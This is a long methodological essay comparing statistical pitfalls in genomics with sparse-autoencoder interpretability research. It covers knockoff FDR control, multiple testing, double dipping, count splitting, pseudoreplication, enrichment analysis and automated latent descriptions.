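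Enkhbayar studied Pythia-70M, a small language model, with an autoencoder of 32,768 latents at one layer. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made a copy of each, and trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables. Each latent then received a score:

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

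If a latent adds nothing about sentiment beyond what the other latents provide, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy, and W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a target FDR of 10%, the method uses the smallest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

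The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it, so at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower. Enkhbayar concluded that about 25% of the latents tested encoded information relevant to sentiment, and that the other 75% were noise or spurious correlations.

### What the 129 latents show

The 75% figure does not follow, because a latent can also fail the test when the evidence is too weak or when another latent carries the same information. If two nearly identical latents both fire on praise, neither adds much to the other, so the method may select neither. Such a pair also weakens the test for the other latents. Enkhbayar's formula limits how much each copy may differ from its original, and one nearly redundant pair lowers this limit for all 512 latents, so the classifier can hardly distinguish the copies from their originals.

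The scores suggest that the method missed some related latents. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Unrelated latents should split about evenly between the two, so the difference, 152, is a rough minimum for the number of related latents. If 10% of the 129 selected latents are false positives, only about 116 of them are related, though chance could explain part of the gap between 116 and 152. Enkhbayar also left 32,256 latents out of the study, many of which may fire rarely but strongly on emotional words.

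About half of the unrelated latents should have negative scores, and the method uses those scores to estimate the error rate. Enkhbayar instead interprets the most negative scores as a sign of misleading latents. On average, the selected latents' scores were 5.4 times as large as the absolute scores of the rest. Selecting the top quarter of any set of scores produces a gap of this kind. For pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, the ratio would be about 2.

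The 10% limit is less well supported than the paper suggests. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but the FDR is an average over many repetitions, and this was one run with one random set of copies. The guarantee also requires knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar draws the copies from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables, which almost never produces an exact zero, but a latent is exactly zero whenever it doesn't fire.

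This mismatch can produce false findings. Suppose only strong activations of latent A predict a positive review, and latent B tends to fire when A is strong but adds no information once A is known. Enkhbayar's classifier only adds up weighted activations, so it can use B to correct for applying the same weight to weak and strong activations of A. B's Gaussian copy matches B's correlation with A but not its tendency to fire when A is strong, so B will usually beat the copy.

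*Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) simulated data from a mixture of three Gaussian distributions. Knockoffs based on a single Gaussian had a false discovery rate of about 56%, compared with 18% for knockoffs based on a mixture. *Panning for Gold* (2016), which introduced this form of knockoffs, found that they instead become too cautious when the estimated correlations follow the sample too closely. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) ties the possible excess of false findings to the error in the estimated distribution, so a good approximation may be enough, but Enkhbayar's results don't show how good the approximation is in this case.

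*Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on a method for finding genes with knockoffs, explains that geneticists can model the distribution of genetic variants well because they have large datasets and established models of inheritance. It also notes that Gaussian copies of such data have no rigorous guarantee. Interpretability researchers have no comparable model of latents, but they can test their copies. The diagnostics in *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) detected invalid copies in simulations. *Panning for Gold* describes a more direct check, which keeps the real variables and simulates labels from a known subset of them. With latents, a researcher could let 50 of the 512 determine the labels, run the method, and count how many of the others it selects.

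The reported accuracy of 77.4% adds little because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences. According to the main text, the classifier used all 1,024 variables. An ordinary least-squares classifier trained on 1,024 columns of random numbers and 4,096 random labels would get about 72% of those labels right. Enkhbayar's classifier has a penalty that limits such overfitting, but it is unclear by how much. According to a caption, however, the classifier used only the 129 selected latents. An accuracy of 77.4% would then be more impressive, since 129 random columns would reach only about 57%.

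Even a perfect test of this kind would not show that Pythia-70M uses the latents. The labels came from people, so the test relates the latents to the sentiment of the reviews, not to the model's output. Replacing the labels with the model's output makes the hypothesis of no relation always false, as Burns, Thomason and Tansey explain in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2020). A network calculates its output from all its inputs, so almost any change to an input alters the output slightly.

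Burns and colleagues replace part of an input with a plausible alternative and test whether the original output was unusually high compared with the new one. In a photograph of two impalas, replacing the left one lowered a network's confidence in the label "impala" from 90.4% to 89.8%, while replacing the right one lowered it to 30.7%. LIME, a popular explanation method, had picked out only the left one.

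In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found a similar gap for latents that had passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They gave Gemma-2-9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and considered 39 latents selected for the task. Switching off the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, but it fits the wider pattern. Across four models, a small push along a selected latent's direction typically had 3% to 5% of the effect implied by a regression on the original activations.

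Carlson's use of latents avoids this objection. If the question is whether two groups of people write about different things, a latent only has to measure the text well, whether or not the language model uses it.

### When almost everything is significant

Biologists with 20 samples need a correlation of about 0.44 to get a p-value below 0.05. Interpretability researchers can have so much data that tiny correlations pass the same test. For a large sample of *n* independent tokens, the test score for a correlation *r* is roughly *r*√*n*, and a score above 1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. With a million tokens, a correlation of 0.002 between a latent and a label gives a score of 2. The latent then accounts for 0.0004% of the variance in the label, which is too little to be useful for nearly any purpose.

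Correcting for multiple tests hardly helps. With a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents, the required z-score rises from 1.96 to about 4.8, so a correlation of 0.005 is still significant. Tokens from the same document are not independent, but more text can make up for that. With enough text, trivial differences between two sets of prompts, such as slightly longer sentences in one set, will make many latents significant. These correlations are real, so a correction for chance should not remove them.

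Researchers therefore have to use the size of the effect to decide which results matter. Many expression studies also require a minimum fold change, the ratio between a gene's average activity in two groups. *Nanofiber Alignment Regulates NIH3T3 Cell Orientation and Cytoskeletal Gene Expression* applied such a threshold to the genes that had passed Benjamini-Hochberg. According to the paper, genes with smaller changes are not necessarily false findings, but larger changes are more likely to be biologically important.

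Filtering in two steps like this shows that a gene's activity changed and that the measured change was large, but not that the true change was large. With few samples, a true change of 20% can easily look like a doubling. It is better to test directly whether the true effect exceeds the minimum. With a million independent tokens this is easy, since the margin of error on a small correlation is about 0.002.

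The minimum has to suit the purpose, and correlation is often the wrong measure for a rare latent. Suppose half of all tokens come from deceptive answers, and a latent fires on one token in 10,000 but only in deceptive answers. Its correlation with deception is 0.01, so a minimum of 0.1 would discard a detector that is never wrong when it fires. For a monitor, the share of alarms that are correct and the share of deceptive answers caught would be more informative. To support a claim about how the model works, the researcher needs to measure how much the output changes when the latent is switched off.

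### Tests that readers don't see

Every correction depends on the number of tests run, which is often larger than the number reported in the paper. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses an autoencoder at each of a model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. If a researcher tested all of them for a link with a label but reported only the best layer, a Bonferroni correction for that layer's 16,384 latents would be 26 times too lenient.

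Benjamini-Hochberg does not solve this. When there are no real effects, it still produces at least one false finding in up to 5% of analyses. If the 26 layers gave independent results, the chance of a finding in at least one of them would be up to 74%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but the researcher may also have tried several prompt wordings, thresholds for counting a latent as active, and dictionary sizes. Since correlated latents tend to produce false findings in large numbers, the layer with the best results could have a long and convincing list of false findings.

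This can happen without anyone cheating. A researcher may try a prompt, see nothing, decide that the prompt was badly worded and write another. *Lies, damn lies, and …. genomics*, a lecture for biologists by Wheat, repeats a well-known list by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis of conditions that make findings less likely to be true. The list includes flexible definitions and analyses, and many teams pursuing significant results with different tests. If twenty teams each examine one model and only the team with a finding publishes, its paper can mislead even if it is honest and complete.

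A corrected list can also mislead if researchers report only the part they like. Of the 160 genes in the breast cancer study, about eight would be false. If a team wrote about only the ten most surprising genes, most of the eight could be among them, because false findings are often surprising. A researcher who picks the five latents with the most vivid descriptions from a list of 129 runs the same risk.

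Researchers can reduce the problem by writing down the model, layer, dictionary and test before they look at the results. Carlson recommends this, and argues that trying many dictionaries is unlikely to produce a desired result because different autoencoders learn partly similar latents. That similarity is more reassuring about large effects than about borderline ones, where a small difference between two dictionaries can decide whether a latent passes. Guo and colleagues label each of their analyses as planned in advance or added later, so readers can tell which results deserve more caution.

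Interpretability researchers can also write the whole search as a program, including the choice of the best layer and prompt, and rerun it on shuffled labels, which was often too slow or expensive in biology. If the best result from the real labels beats the best result in 99 of 100 shuffled runs, that comparison accounts for every choice in the program and for the correlations between latents. The shuffling has to keep dependent examples together, and it tests only for an association with the labels, which even networks with random weights can show. It also can't account for prompts that the researcher tried by hand and didn't include in the program.

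## Using the same data to find a component and to test it

In the knockoff study, people had labelled the film reviews without seeing any latents, so the labels did not depend on the activations. Researchers often have no such labels. They search a table for groups, then use the same table to test whether the groups differ. This is double dipping, or using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix it, because each p-value is already wrong.

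### Two clusters from one cloud

Suppose 100 measurements come from a single bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A clustering program told to form two groups will cut the data near the middle. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, and the standard deviation within each half is about 0.6. An ordinary t-test on two groups of 50 therefore gives a score of about 13, when 2 would be enough for significance. The groups differ because the program put the high values in one and the low values in the other. With 10,000 measurements, the score would be about 130.

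Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules in each cell separately. Biologists often cluster the cells to find cell types, then use the same counts to test which genes differ between the clusters. In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) simulated 500 cells with five genes. They drew every count from the same Poisson distribution, so there were no real groups to find. When they split the cells into two clusters and tested the genes on the same counts, all five had small p-values. At the time, the tutorials for Seurat and Monocle3, two popular programs for single-cell data, also clustered and tested on the same counts.

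The harm from double dipping depends on how distinct the groups are. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, calculated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. When the data contained no real difference, only 37% of the intervals included the true value. When the real groups were far apart, 91% did, because almost any sample would have led to the same clusters. Double dipping is therefore most harmful when patterns are weak, which is when researchers most need a reliable test.

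Clustering half of the cells and testing the other half doesn't fix the problem, because the test cells have no cluster labels and the researcher has to use their counts to assign them. In the bell-curve example, the training half gives a cut near 0, and every new measurement above 0 goes into the upper group, so that group has the higher average by construction. In a simulation without any real differences, Neufeld and colleagues found that splitting the cells this way still gave p-values that were too small.

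### Choosing genes before cross-validation

Microarray researchers had made a similar mistake when they built classifiers for cancer. They had few samples, so they usually estimated accuracy by cross-validation, in which they left out some samples, trained on the rest, predicted the ones left out, and repeated this until every sample had been left out. Many researchers used all the samples to choose the genes before leaving any out.

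*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation of the effect. Each dataset had 20 samples with random values for 6,000 genes, and the researchers arbitrarily labeled ten samples class 1 and ten class 2. No classifier can do better than guessing on new samples of this kind. When the researchers chose genes using all 20 samples and then cross-validated, they got zero errors in 90.2% of the datasets. Without cross-validation, the figure was 98.2%. When they left one sample out before choosing the genes in each round of cross-validation, the median was 11 errors out of 20.

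The error rate is so low because a gene gets onto the list by happening to match the labels in all 20 samples, including the one the researcher later leaves out.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found the same problem in real measurements. They shuffled the labels "tumour" and "normal" on 62 samples of colon tissue, each with measurements of 2,000 genes. Classifiers with 128 selected genes had an average error close to zero if all the samples were used to select the genes, and between 40% and 45% if gene selection was part of the cross-validation. With the true labels, a classifier with three genes seemed to have an error of 6.5%, but the corrected estimate was about 15%. The genes carried information about cancer, so here the mistake exaggerated a real finding.

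Simon gives an example from a well-known breast cancer study. Among patients who remained free of disease for five years, the classifier's estimated error was 27% without proper cross-validation and 41% with it. The researchers reported both figures but put the 41% in supplementary material on a website, and the 27% received more attention.

Error estimates can also be too low when researchers cross-validate every classifier correctly but report only the best one. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried 124 variants of standard classifiers on the colon data with shuffled labels. The best variant typically had an error of 31%. Always guessing "tumour" would give an error of 35%, since 40 of the 62 samples were tumours, so the best variant looked slightly better than that even though the labels were meaningless. On shuffled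 data from a study of prostate cancer, the best error was typically 41%.

### Splitting each count in two

For clustering, Neufeld and colleagues proposed count splitting, which divides the counts instead of the cells. It randomly assigns each RNA molecule, with equal probability, to a training table or a test table. Both tables contain every cell and gene, so the researcher can cluster the cells with the training counts and compare the test counts between those clusters without having to label new cells.

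It may seem that the two tables must depend on each other. If a count of 10 puts seven molecules in the training table, the other three have to go in the test table. But a high training count also suggests that the total was high, and for Poisson counts these two effects cancel exactly. Let λ be the average count and ε the probability that a molecule goes into the training table. The probability of *a* molecules in the training table and *b* in the test table is

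P(a, b) = [e^(−λ) λ^(a+b) / (a+b)!] × [(a+b)! / (a! b!)] × ε^a (1−ε)^b

After cancelling (a+b)!, this becomes

P(a, b) = [e^(−ελ) (ελ)^a / a!] × [e^(−(1−ε)λ) ((1−ε)λ)^b / b!]

Each bracket is a Poisson probability that involves only one of the two tables, so the counts in the two tables are independent, with averages ελ and (1−ε)λ. Splitting the counts leaves less information for each step. With an even split, which Neufeld and colleagues recommend, an estimated difference has about twice the variance it would have with all the counts.

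This works only for Poisson counts. In general, the covariance of the two parts is

ε(1−ε) × (variance of the count − average of the count)

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its average, so the covariance between the two parts of a split count is zero. Gene expression usually varies more than that, which leaves the parts positively correlated. In the negative binomial, a common model of expression counts, the variance is μ + μ²/b, where μ is the average and a smaller b means more variation. If μ/b is 1, the two halves of an even split have a correlation of 1/3. If μ/b is 10, the correlation is 0.83, and count splitting is hardly better than double dipping. Neufeld and colleagues estimated that μ/b was mostly below 1 in a dataset of stem cells turning into heart muscle.

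### What splitting requires

*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to many other distributions, including the bell curve and the negative binomial. For a measurement from a bell curve, the method takes a fraction of the value and adds random noise to get one part, then subtracts that part from the measurement to get the other. The noise has to be scaled to the measurement's true variance. If the researcher assumes too small a variance, the two parts are positively correlated, and if too large, they are negatively correlated.

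Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, object that researchers can't know this variance before they know the clusters. Suppose a gene's expression averages −2 in one cell type and 2 in another, with a variance of 1 within each type. Across all the cells, the variance is 5. A researcher who doesn't yet know the types can estimate only this overall variance, and splitting the data with noise of that size makes the two parts negatively correlated within each type. If the clustering then wrongly divides one type in two, the test will tend to find a difference between the pieces.

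Another problem is that the method usually splits each gene separately, although genes vary together. A gene's training counts are then independent of its own test counts, but they can still predict the test counts of a related gene. Hivert and colleagues took 454 white blood cells of one kind from a single donor, in which they expected no clusters, and kept the 500 most variable genes. They split the counts using the negative binomial distribution, clustered the cells with the training part and tested the genes with the other part. The false-positive rate was 100%. It fell to 5% when they tested each gene on clusters found from that gene alone.

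Whether all of these results are false depends on the question. If the cells vary gradually in activity, many genes really are expressed more at one end of the range than at the other, even though there are no separate cell types. Neufeld and colleagues test whether a gene's underlying activity varies with the estimated groups, and a gradient is enough to make it vary. Biologists who want to know whether the groups are distinct need a different test, such as comparing the data with artificial tables like those for glioblastoma.

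Two other approaches avoid splitting individual values. Selective inference uses all the data for both steps, but compares the observed difference with the differences that would usually occur among datasets that lead to the same clusters. In the bell-curve example, a difference of 1.6 between the halves would then be unremarkable. The calculation has to suit the clustering method, and it can give infinitely wide confidence intervals when the evidence is weak. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2024) clusters and tests each half of the cells separately, and favours genes that differ in the same direction in both halves. If there are no groups, the halves will probably disagree. But if the data form a cloud that is longer in one direction, clustering could divide both halves across the long side, and they would then agree.

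### When an encoder reads the test data

A 2026 result on single-cell data is particularly relevant to sparse autoencoders. Topic models describe each cell as a mixture of gene programs, which are sets of genes that cells tend to use together. In many topic models, an encoder takes a cell's counts and computes how much the cell uses each program, much as a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes latents from a token's activations.

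Qu (2026), in *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting*, tested such models on 104,400 blood cells from people with and without the disease lupus. In each run, Qu shuffled the counts of 300 genes among cells of the same type and donor, so those genes had no real connection to any program. A test at the 0.05 level should link them to a program about 5% of the time. These were the actual rates:

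| Model | Same counts for everything | Two-way split | Three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu's neural topic model | 36% | 38% | 7.7% |
| LDVAE (neural) | 59% | 56% | 7.3% |
| scETM (neural) | 51% | 57% | 7.0% |
| Matrix factorisation | 25% | 17% | 5.7% |

The usual two-way split did not help the neural models because the encoder still needed the test counts, which included the gene under test, to estimate how much each cell used a program. Qu therefore used one third of the counts to train the model, another third as the encoder's input, and the last third for the test. This removed most of the false positives, but the neural models' false positive rates stayed above 5%.

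### Held-out text and a latent's own direction

In many autoencoders, the encoder weights that determine when a latent fires point in roughly the same direction as its decoder column. A researcher who tests whether the tokens on which the latent fires differ from other tokens along that direction will therefore find a difference by construction.

As in the bell-curve example, a meaningless direction would pass the test. Suppose the activations are normally distributed, with no other structure. A researcher picks a random direction and defines a latent that fires on every token more than two standard deviations along it. The latent will fire on 2.3% of tokens. Those tokens will average 2.4 standard deviations along the direction, and the rest will average close to 0. New documents will give the same result because the same cutoff determines which of their tokens count as active.

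Count splitting does not easily solve this problem for neural networks, because it divides the random variation in an RNA count, and a network's activations have almost no measurement noise to divide.

Labels from outside the network remove the circularity. Suppose a researcher thinks that a latent detects complaints and chooses the latent and the test in advance. People who have not seen the activations then read new documents and mark which ones are complaints. Because the activations no longer determine the groups, the p-value has its usual meaning, as long as the researcher treats each document as one observation. If the readers could see where the latent fires, the labels would no longer be independent of the activations, because readers might mark a borderline document as a complaint when the latent fires on it.

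### Explanations, layers and steering strengths

Researchers can also double dip with good labels or clear examples if they use the same ones to make a choice and to report how well it works. For example, a language model usually writes an automated explanation of a latent after reading the texts that activate the latent most. If the researcher scores the explanation on those same texts, it can score well because it mentions details that the texts share by chance.

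Suppose the language model chooses a description from 1,000 properties, such as "mentions the sea", each of which is true of 10% of all texts and unrelated to the latent. The chance that at least five of the ten top examples have a given property is about 0.16%, so one or two of the 1,000 will probably be that common. A description based on one of them would fit at least half of the top examples, but only about 10% of new texts on which the latent fires. Scoring the description on new examples would expose the mistake. Testing it on newly written sentences, as Shafran and colleagues did, also avoids reusing the original texts.

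Choosing the best latent for a task on the test examples also inflates its score. If 32,768 latents all guess at random on 200 test examples with two equally common labels, the best of them will get about 65% right. With 2,000 examples, the best would get about 55%. Choosing the best layer has a smaller effect because there are fewer layers, but it can still exaggerate real results. If probes at 26 layers are each correct 70% of the time on new text, the best of them would score about 76% on 200 test examples if their errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers are similar.

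Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and the researcher has to choose that multiple, the steering strength. Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark of 100 questions, and the researcher tries ten strengths that have no real effect. If the ten scores varied independently, the best would be about 58% on average. Here too the scores would be correlated, because the questions are the same. The researcher should choose the strength on one set of questions and report the result on another.

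Researchers can handle all these choices by dividing the documents or questions into three sets, training on the first, making every choice on the second, and using the third only once, for the final score. There is usually enough text to do this. Reporting the score on the second set alongside the final score would also show how much the selection inflated the result. This inflation depends on how many examples there are and how many alternatives were tried, so the genomic figures are a poor guide to its size.

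### Cells of one patient, tokens of one document

Held-out data can still give false confidence if researchers count dependent measurements as independent, an error called pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example in which researchers measure two rats ten times each to test whether their population has an average of 50. The p-value is 0.00000027 if they treat the 20 measurements as independent, and 0.287 if they count each rat as one observation.

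Single-cell studies made this mistake easy to make, since one patient can provide thousands of cells. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair and colleagues, 2021) simulated samples with natural variation between them, then randomly labeled each one "control" or "treatment". Methods that treated every cell as a separate observation found hundreds of genes that seemed to differ between the two groups, because they counted ordinary variation between samples as an effect of the treatment.

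One remedy, pseudobulk, adds up the counts of all the cells in a sample and compares the samples. Another, the mixed model, keeps the individual cells but includes a random shift for each person. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, favoured mixed models because they found pseudobulk too cautious. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, corrected what they saw as flaws in that comparison and found that pseudobulk did better. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, which compared 18 methods, also favoured pseudobulk overall. Both sides agree that treating cells as independent is wrong.

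Tokens in a document resemble cells in a patient. If every document has *m* tokens and two tokens from the same document have a correlation of ρ, then *n* tokens in total carry about as much information about an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. Take 100 documents of 200 tokens each, with a correlation of 0.1. The 20,000 tokens are worth 20,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 957 independent ones. A test that compares two sets of documents and counts all 20,000 tokens would use a standard error about 4.6 times too small. At the 0.05 level, it would report a difference about two-thirds of the time when there was none.

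Lengthening each document to 400 tokens raises the effective number of tokens only from 957 to 978, whereas doubling the number of documents would double it. The simplest solution, equivalent to pseudobulk, is to average the latent's activation over each document and compare the 100 averages.

The formula assumes that all tokens in a document have the same label. If labels vary within documents, as noun and verb labels do, the researcher can compare tokens within each document, just as biologists can compare patients within a batch. Documents can also depend on one another, for example if many use the same template.

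As with batches, researchers have to put all of a document in either the training set or the test set, or a probe may only detect the document's topic or style. Count splitting has a similar problem in biology. It puts every cell in both tables, so a difference between two patients appears in both, and researchers can mistake it for a difference between healthy and ill people.

Steering experiments can have the same problem. A researcher who samples 50 answers to each of 20 prompts has 1,000 answers but only 20 prompts. The extra answers make the estimate for each prompt more precise, but they are little help in predicting how steering would work on other prompts.

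## Naming components with gene sets and automated explanations

A component that passes these tests is still just a list of genes or a direction in activation space, and researchers want to know what it represents. Biologists usually compare the genes with published lists of genes that share a function. Interpretability researchers usually ask a language model to describe the texts that activate a latent. Both methods can produce a convincing name for a meaningless component.

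### Enrichment analysis

The best-known collection of gene lists is the Gene Ontology (GO), a vocabulary of thousands of terms such as "cell adhesion". Curators annotate each gene with the terms for its known functions. The terms form a hierarchy, so a gene annotated with a narrow term also belongs to the broader categories above it. *GeneTools*, a paper about software for working with such annotations, cites a review that found annotation databases incomplete and sometimes imprecise or wrong.

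Enrichment analysis tests whether a list of genes contains more members of a category than expected by chance. The researcher starts with the list, such as the genes in a module, and chooses a background, the set of genes that could have been on the list. For each category, they count the members on the list and calculate the probability of finding at least that many in a random draw of the same size from the background.

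Suppose the background contains 20,000 genes, 400 of them belong to a category, and the list has 100 genes. The category makes up 2% of the background, so a random list would contain two of its genes on average. The actual list contains eight. The probability of exactly *k* members is

P(k) = C(400, k) × C(19,600, 100 − k) / C(20,000, 100)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* genes from *n*. Adding up the probabilities for eight or more gives a p-value of about 0.001. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

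If the researcher tests 5,000 categories of this size, about five will have eight or more hits by chance, so the p-values need a correction. *Predicting protein-protein interactions in Arabidopsis thaliana* left out categories with fewer than 20 genes, applied the Bonferroni correction and required a corrected p-value below 0.01. With 5,000 categories, the list in the example would need 12 hits instead of eight to meet that threshold.

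Correlated genes are a problem here too, because the test treats the genes on the list as independent draws. Suppose genes come in groups of four that always enter the list together and belong to the same categories. The list then consists of 25 groups, and two groups from the category are enough for eight hits. The chance of that is about 9%, compared with 0.1% if the genes were independent.

The choice of background can matter even more. Suppose the laboratory can detect only 5,000 of the 20,000 genes in the tissue it studies, and all 400 genes in the category are among them. Only detectable genes can make the list, and the category makes up 8% of those, so eight hits is the number expected by chance. A researcher who used the whole genome as background would have discovered only that the category is active in this tissue. *The PinkThing for analysing ChIP profiling data in their genomic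 context* describes a program that can use either the whole genome or a second set of genes as background, but the user has to supply a suitable set.

### Stories from genomes without selection

A significant category is often only the start of interpretation. *Supporting cognition in systems biology analysis* followed 15 scientists studying different diseases. All of them started with candidate genes from earlier experiments and looked for links to genes already associated with their disease, hoping to find "a plausible, credible biological story".

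In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling* (2012), Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues examined whether such a story is evidence that the genes are the right ones. They studied genome scans rather than gene expression. These scans search DNA for traces of recent natural selection, and researchers interpret the resulting gene lists in the same way as lists from expression studies. They simulated 100 datasets of fruit fly X chromosomes without any selection. A standard program scored 10,000 points along the chromosome, and they kept the genes at or near the highest-scoring 0.5% of points. This gave an average of 43 genes per dataset, all false positives.

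Enrichment analysis found at least one significant category in 77 of the 100 simulated datasets, and more than ten in 16 of them. A real dataset from North Carolina had nine significant categories, well within the range of the simulated ones.

Part of the problem was the correction for multiple tests. Even random lists of 50 genes from the X chromosome had a significant category 34% of the time, perhaps because the software searched several databases and corrected for each one separately. The selection of genes was also biased by length. Evenly spaced points are more likely to land on long genes, so a category with many long genes can look enriched. Pavlidis and colleagues had correctly limited the background to genes on the X chromosome, but those genes were not all equally likely to be selected.

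They then took the three highest-scoring genes from the first simulated dataset and searched the literature as if the results were real. One gene responds to starvation and light, which could have mattered to flies that moved from Africa to Europe. Another takes part in the immune response. They found little direct evidence about the third, but its protein interacts with the proteins of two genes that earlier studies had linked to selection. They could therefore give each gene a reasonable role in adapting to Europe.

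A story supports a finding only if it is easier to construct when the finding is true than when it is false. Suppose a literature search produces a plausible story for 95% of the genes that were under selection and 90% of those that were not. If the probability that a gene was under selection was 50% before the search, finding a plausible story raises it to 51%.

### Much-studied genes

Some genes are especially easy to tell stories about. In *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, Gillis and Pavlidis (2011) ranked human genes roughly by how many GO categories they belong to, and used this one ranking to predict the members of every category. (This is Paul Pavlidis, not the Pavlos Pavlidis who led the study of genome scans.) On average, a random member of a category ranked above a random non-member 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

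They point out that this figure is circular because they built the ranking from the same categories. But the ranking also worked on separate lists of disease genes. It put a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease above another gene 78% of the time, compared with 74% for an established algorithm that used protein interaction data. The average across 4,069 such lists was 76%, even though the ranking contained no information about any particular disease.

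Gillis and Pavlidis leave open whether the top genes have more functions or have only attracted more research. In either case, a list with many such genes can look enriched for a category without being specifically connected to it. A preliminary analysis suggested that these genes are also more likely to appear on lists of differentially expressed genes, so Gillis and Pavlidis expected the problem to affect enrichment analysis too. They recommend comparing any predicted list with the general ranking. If the two are similar, the prediction may have little to do with the function in question. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (2013), Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the use of the Gene Ontology as a gold standard.

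### How a language model describes a latent

Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of the Gene Ontology for latents, and with millions of latents, nobody can read the examples for all of them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that most pipelines follow a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. The researcher runs a large body of text through the model and collects the passages with the highest activations. A language model then reads these passages, with the activation at each token, and writes a description. *DECODE* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A good description would link this latent to spelling mistakes.

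Researchers score a description by how well it predicts where the latent activates. In detection, a second language model receives the description and some texts, and predicts which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, it receives texts with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the latent activates on those tokens. In simulation, it estimates the activation at every token, and the score is usually the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

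*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows a fairly careful version of this procedure. The explaining model receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test uses different articles, with up to 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's.

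The procedure resembles enrichment analysis, with top passages instead of a gene list and inactive passages as the background. This analogy is based on how the two procedures work, not on a published comparison. But a biologist can correct for testing 5,000 categories, while a language model can generate a practically unlimited number of descriptions, so researchers have to rely on scoring descriptions on new text instead.

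The background causes similar problems for gene sets and automated explanations. Suppose a latent fires only on clauses that end a contract, which appear in one passage in 2,000, and its description is "legal text", which fits one passage in 50. In a test with equal numbers of active and random inactive passages, a judge who follows the description will be right about 99% of the time, even though only one legal passage in 40 activates the latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore also tests descriptions on harder inactive passages, which activate a latent with a similar direction.

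### The BERT illusion

Top examples can also mislead because they depend on the collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events. In novels, they were about characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone looking at only one collection would have found a clear meaning for the neuron.

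To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that most activated a neuron, 27 of 33 sets that lay furthest along a random direction, and only 4 of 29 random sets. The patterns therefore don't seem to be good evidence that the neurons are meaningful, since random directions produced them about as often. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

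Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will often come from one cluster and share a topic, even if the direction has no meaning. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the top sentences along the same direction come from a different cluster in each collection. They did find some directions along which a word's frequency changed steadily, which is better evidence that a direction has meaning than its top ten sentences alone.

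Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean coordinates of BERT's final output, not the MLP neurons described earlier, so it is less surprising that random directions did equally well. The result shows that a consistent set of top examples is weak evidence of meaning, but not that latents are equally arbitrary. Researchers have since found high explanation scores even in networks with random weights. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections of text.

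### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, language models often produce descriptions as vague as "variety of words on variety of topics". More specific descriptions can still fit many latents. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled latents from two language models. The latents had only 235 distinct labels, and 101 latents were labelled "plural nouns". About 82% had the same label as at least one other latent.

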